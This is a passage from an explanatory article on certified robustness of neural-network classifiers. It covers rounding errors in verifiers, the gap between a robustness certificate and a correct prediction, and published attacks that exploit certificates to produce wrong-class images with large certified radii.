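Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the radius. The size of the CIFAR-10 network does not explain its large loss, because a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 points.

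ERAN, an older verifier that also covers rounding, lost much more than Murray's check. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified fell from 41.26% to 3.00% for ERAN, although Murray's test undercounted its rounding errors. For Murray's check, the share fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. The two tools certify different threat sets, so only the sizes of the falls are comparable.

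Neither tool certifies anything in half precision, which stores about three digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that specialised chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind Murray's program, but not the program itself, which is written separately in Python.

The most direct fix is to verify the code that will run, but this is not yet practical. Manino and colleagues give an example of an error such a check can catch. The function x/(1 + |x|) should never fall as x rises, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 at 15 and 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. They ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one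 in 3%, so about one in five of the verdicts they reached was wrong.

The underlying theorems still hold despite rounding. The fault is in the implementation, which uses a theorem about a calculation without rounding as a guarantee for one with rounding.

### One certificate covers one input

Jin and colleagues define a robustness certificate as a radius around one input within which the classifier's output does not change. The definition does not refer to the correct class, so even in exact arithmetic, a certificate around a misclassified input proves only that the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout that radius.

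On hard tasks, many inputs certified as robust are misclassified. In Murray's tests with exact arithmetic, the check certified 82.88% of the HIGGS inputs, but only 62.69% of all inputs were both certified and correctly classified, so almost a quarter of the certificates were for wrong answers. That share was 22% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.5% on MNIST.

A certificate is still some evidence that the network's prediction is correct. The HIGGS network was right on 76% of the inputs that passed the check and 54% of those that failed, on a task where guessing would get about half. This is a tendency in the data, and the proof does not guarantee it.

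Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a robustness proof. If it is 65% on 10,000 test images, a defender can expect about 65%, give or take one point, on new images from the same source. This average guarantees nothing about any particular image, and it could change with a new camera or a new group of customers. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues allows for such shifts, but it also covers only an average.

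A defender who wants a guarantee for a new input has to run the verifier on it. Murray's check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, so this is feasible for some networks. Branch and bound, which can take minutes per image, is too slow for most live systems.

A certificate for a received input is useful even if an attacker has already changed that input. If the input passes the check at radius ε and the attacker moved it by at most ε, the original lies in the certified ball, so the attack did not change the predicted class. That class may still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the original. The system also needs a rule for inputs that fail the check. A system that used Murray's CIFAR-10 network and refused all such inputs would turn away more than half of what it received.

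Certificates can also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to find very small adversarial changes. If the certified radius is 0.3, for example, the attacker can skip all changes smaller than that, because none of them will alter the classifier's output. The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller.

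Readers may mistake a robustness certificate for proof that a prediction is correct, or a test-set average for a guarantee about each input. These are errors of interpretation, not faults in the method or the program. Checking every input as it arrives shows whether that particular input is certified, but no robustness proof can show that the prediction is correct.

### Strong certificates for the wrong class

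An attacker who is not confined to the certified ball can produce a misclassified input with a larger certified radius than the original input. The two-feature classifier from the opening section is correct at (1, 0.5), and no l-infinity change below 1/3 can alter its answer there. If the attacker moves each feature by 1, to (0, 1.5), the margin becomes −2. The classifier then outputs the wrong class with a certified radius of 2/3, twice the original.

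*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that alters photographs to make a classifier choose a wrong class with a strong certificate. The attack penalises changes that are not smooth, that shift the overall colour, or that affect red, green and blue differently, but it does not limit their size. The result is often a soft pattern of lighter and darker areas, which is large in every pixel norm but easy for a person to overlook.

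Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the attack makes it assign most of the copies to the same wrong class. The table compares the average certified radii of natural and attacked images.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
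| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their images have larger radii on average, but this is false for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so a full search might find larger radii. Even the smaller radii would mislead a system that accepts any image with a radius above, say, 0.3.

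The same paper also reports attacks on networks trained with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the larger networks certified a wrong class for an average of 32.7% of attacked images and the correct class for only 28.8% of natural images. At 2/255, the figures were 50.2% and 46.1%. The paper's text gives only about 15% for the smaller radius, which contradicts its table. With either figure, a certificate is poor evidence that an image is genuine.

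Each of these certificates correctly proves that small changes to the attacked image do not alter the class the classifier assigns to it. Ghiasi and colleagues say so, and warn against treating a certificate as evidence that the label is right. The problem is partly that misreading and partly the choice of threat set, which leaves out changes that an attacker can make.

A larger ball would cover more of these changes, but it would also contain images that people put in another class, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. A better fix is to prove robustness over the set of inputs the attacker can produce. This is easiest where the attacker's limits are concrete, as with the prices in fraud detection. For photographs, a defender can add a separate test for unusual inputs, but that test has no guarantee unless someone proves one for it too.
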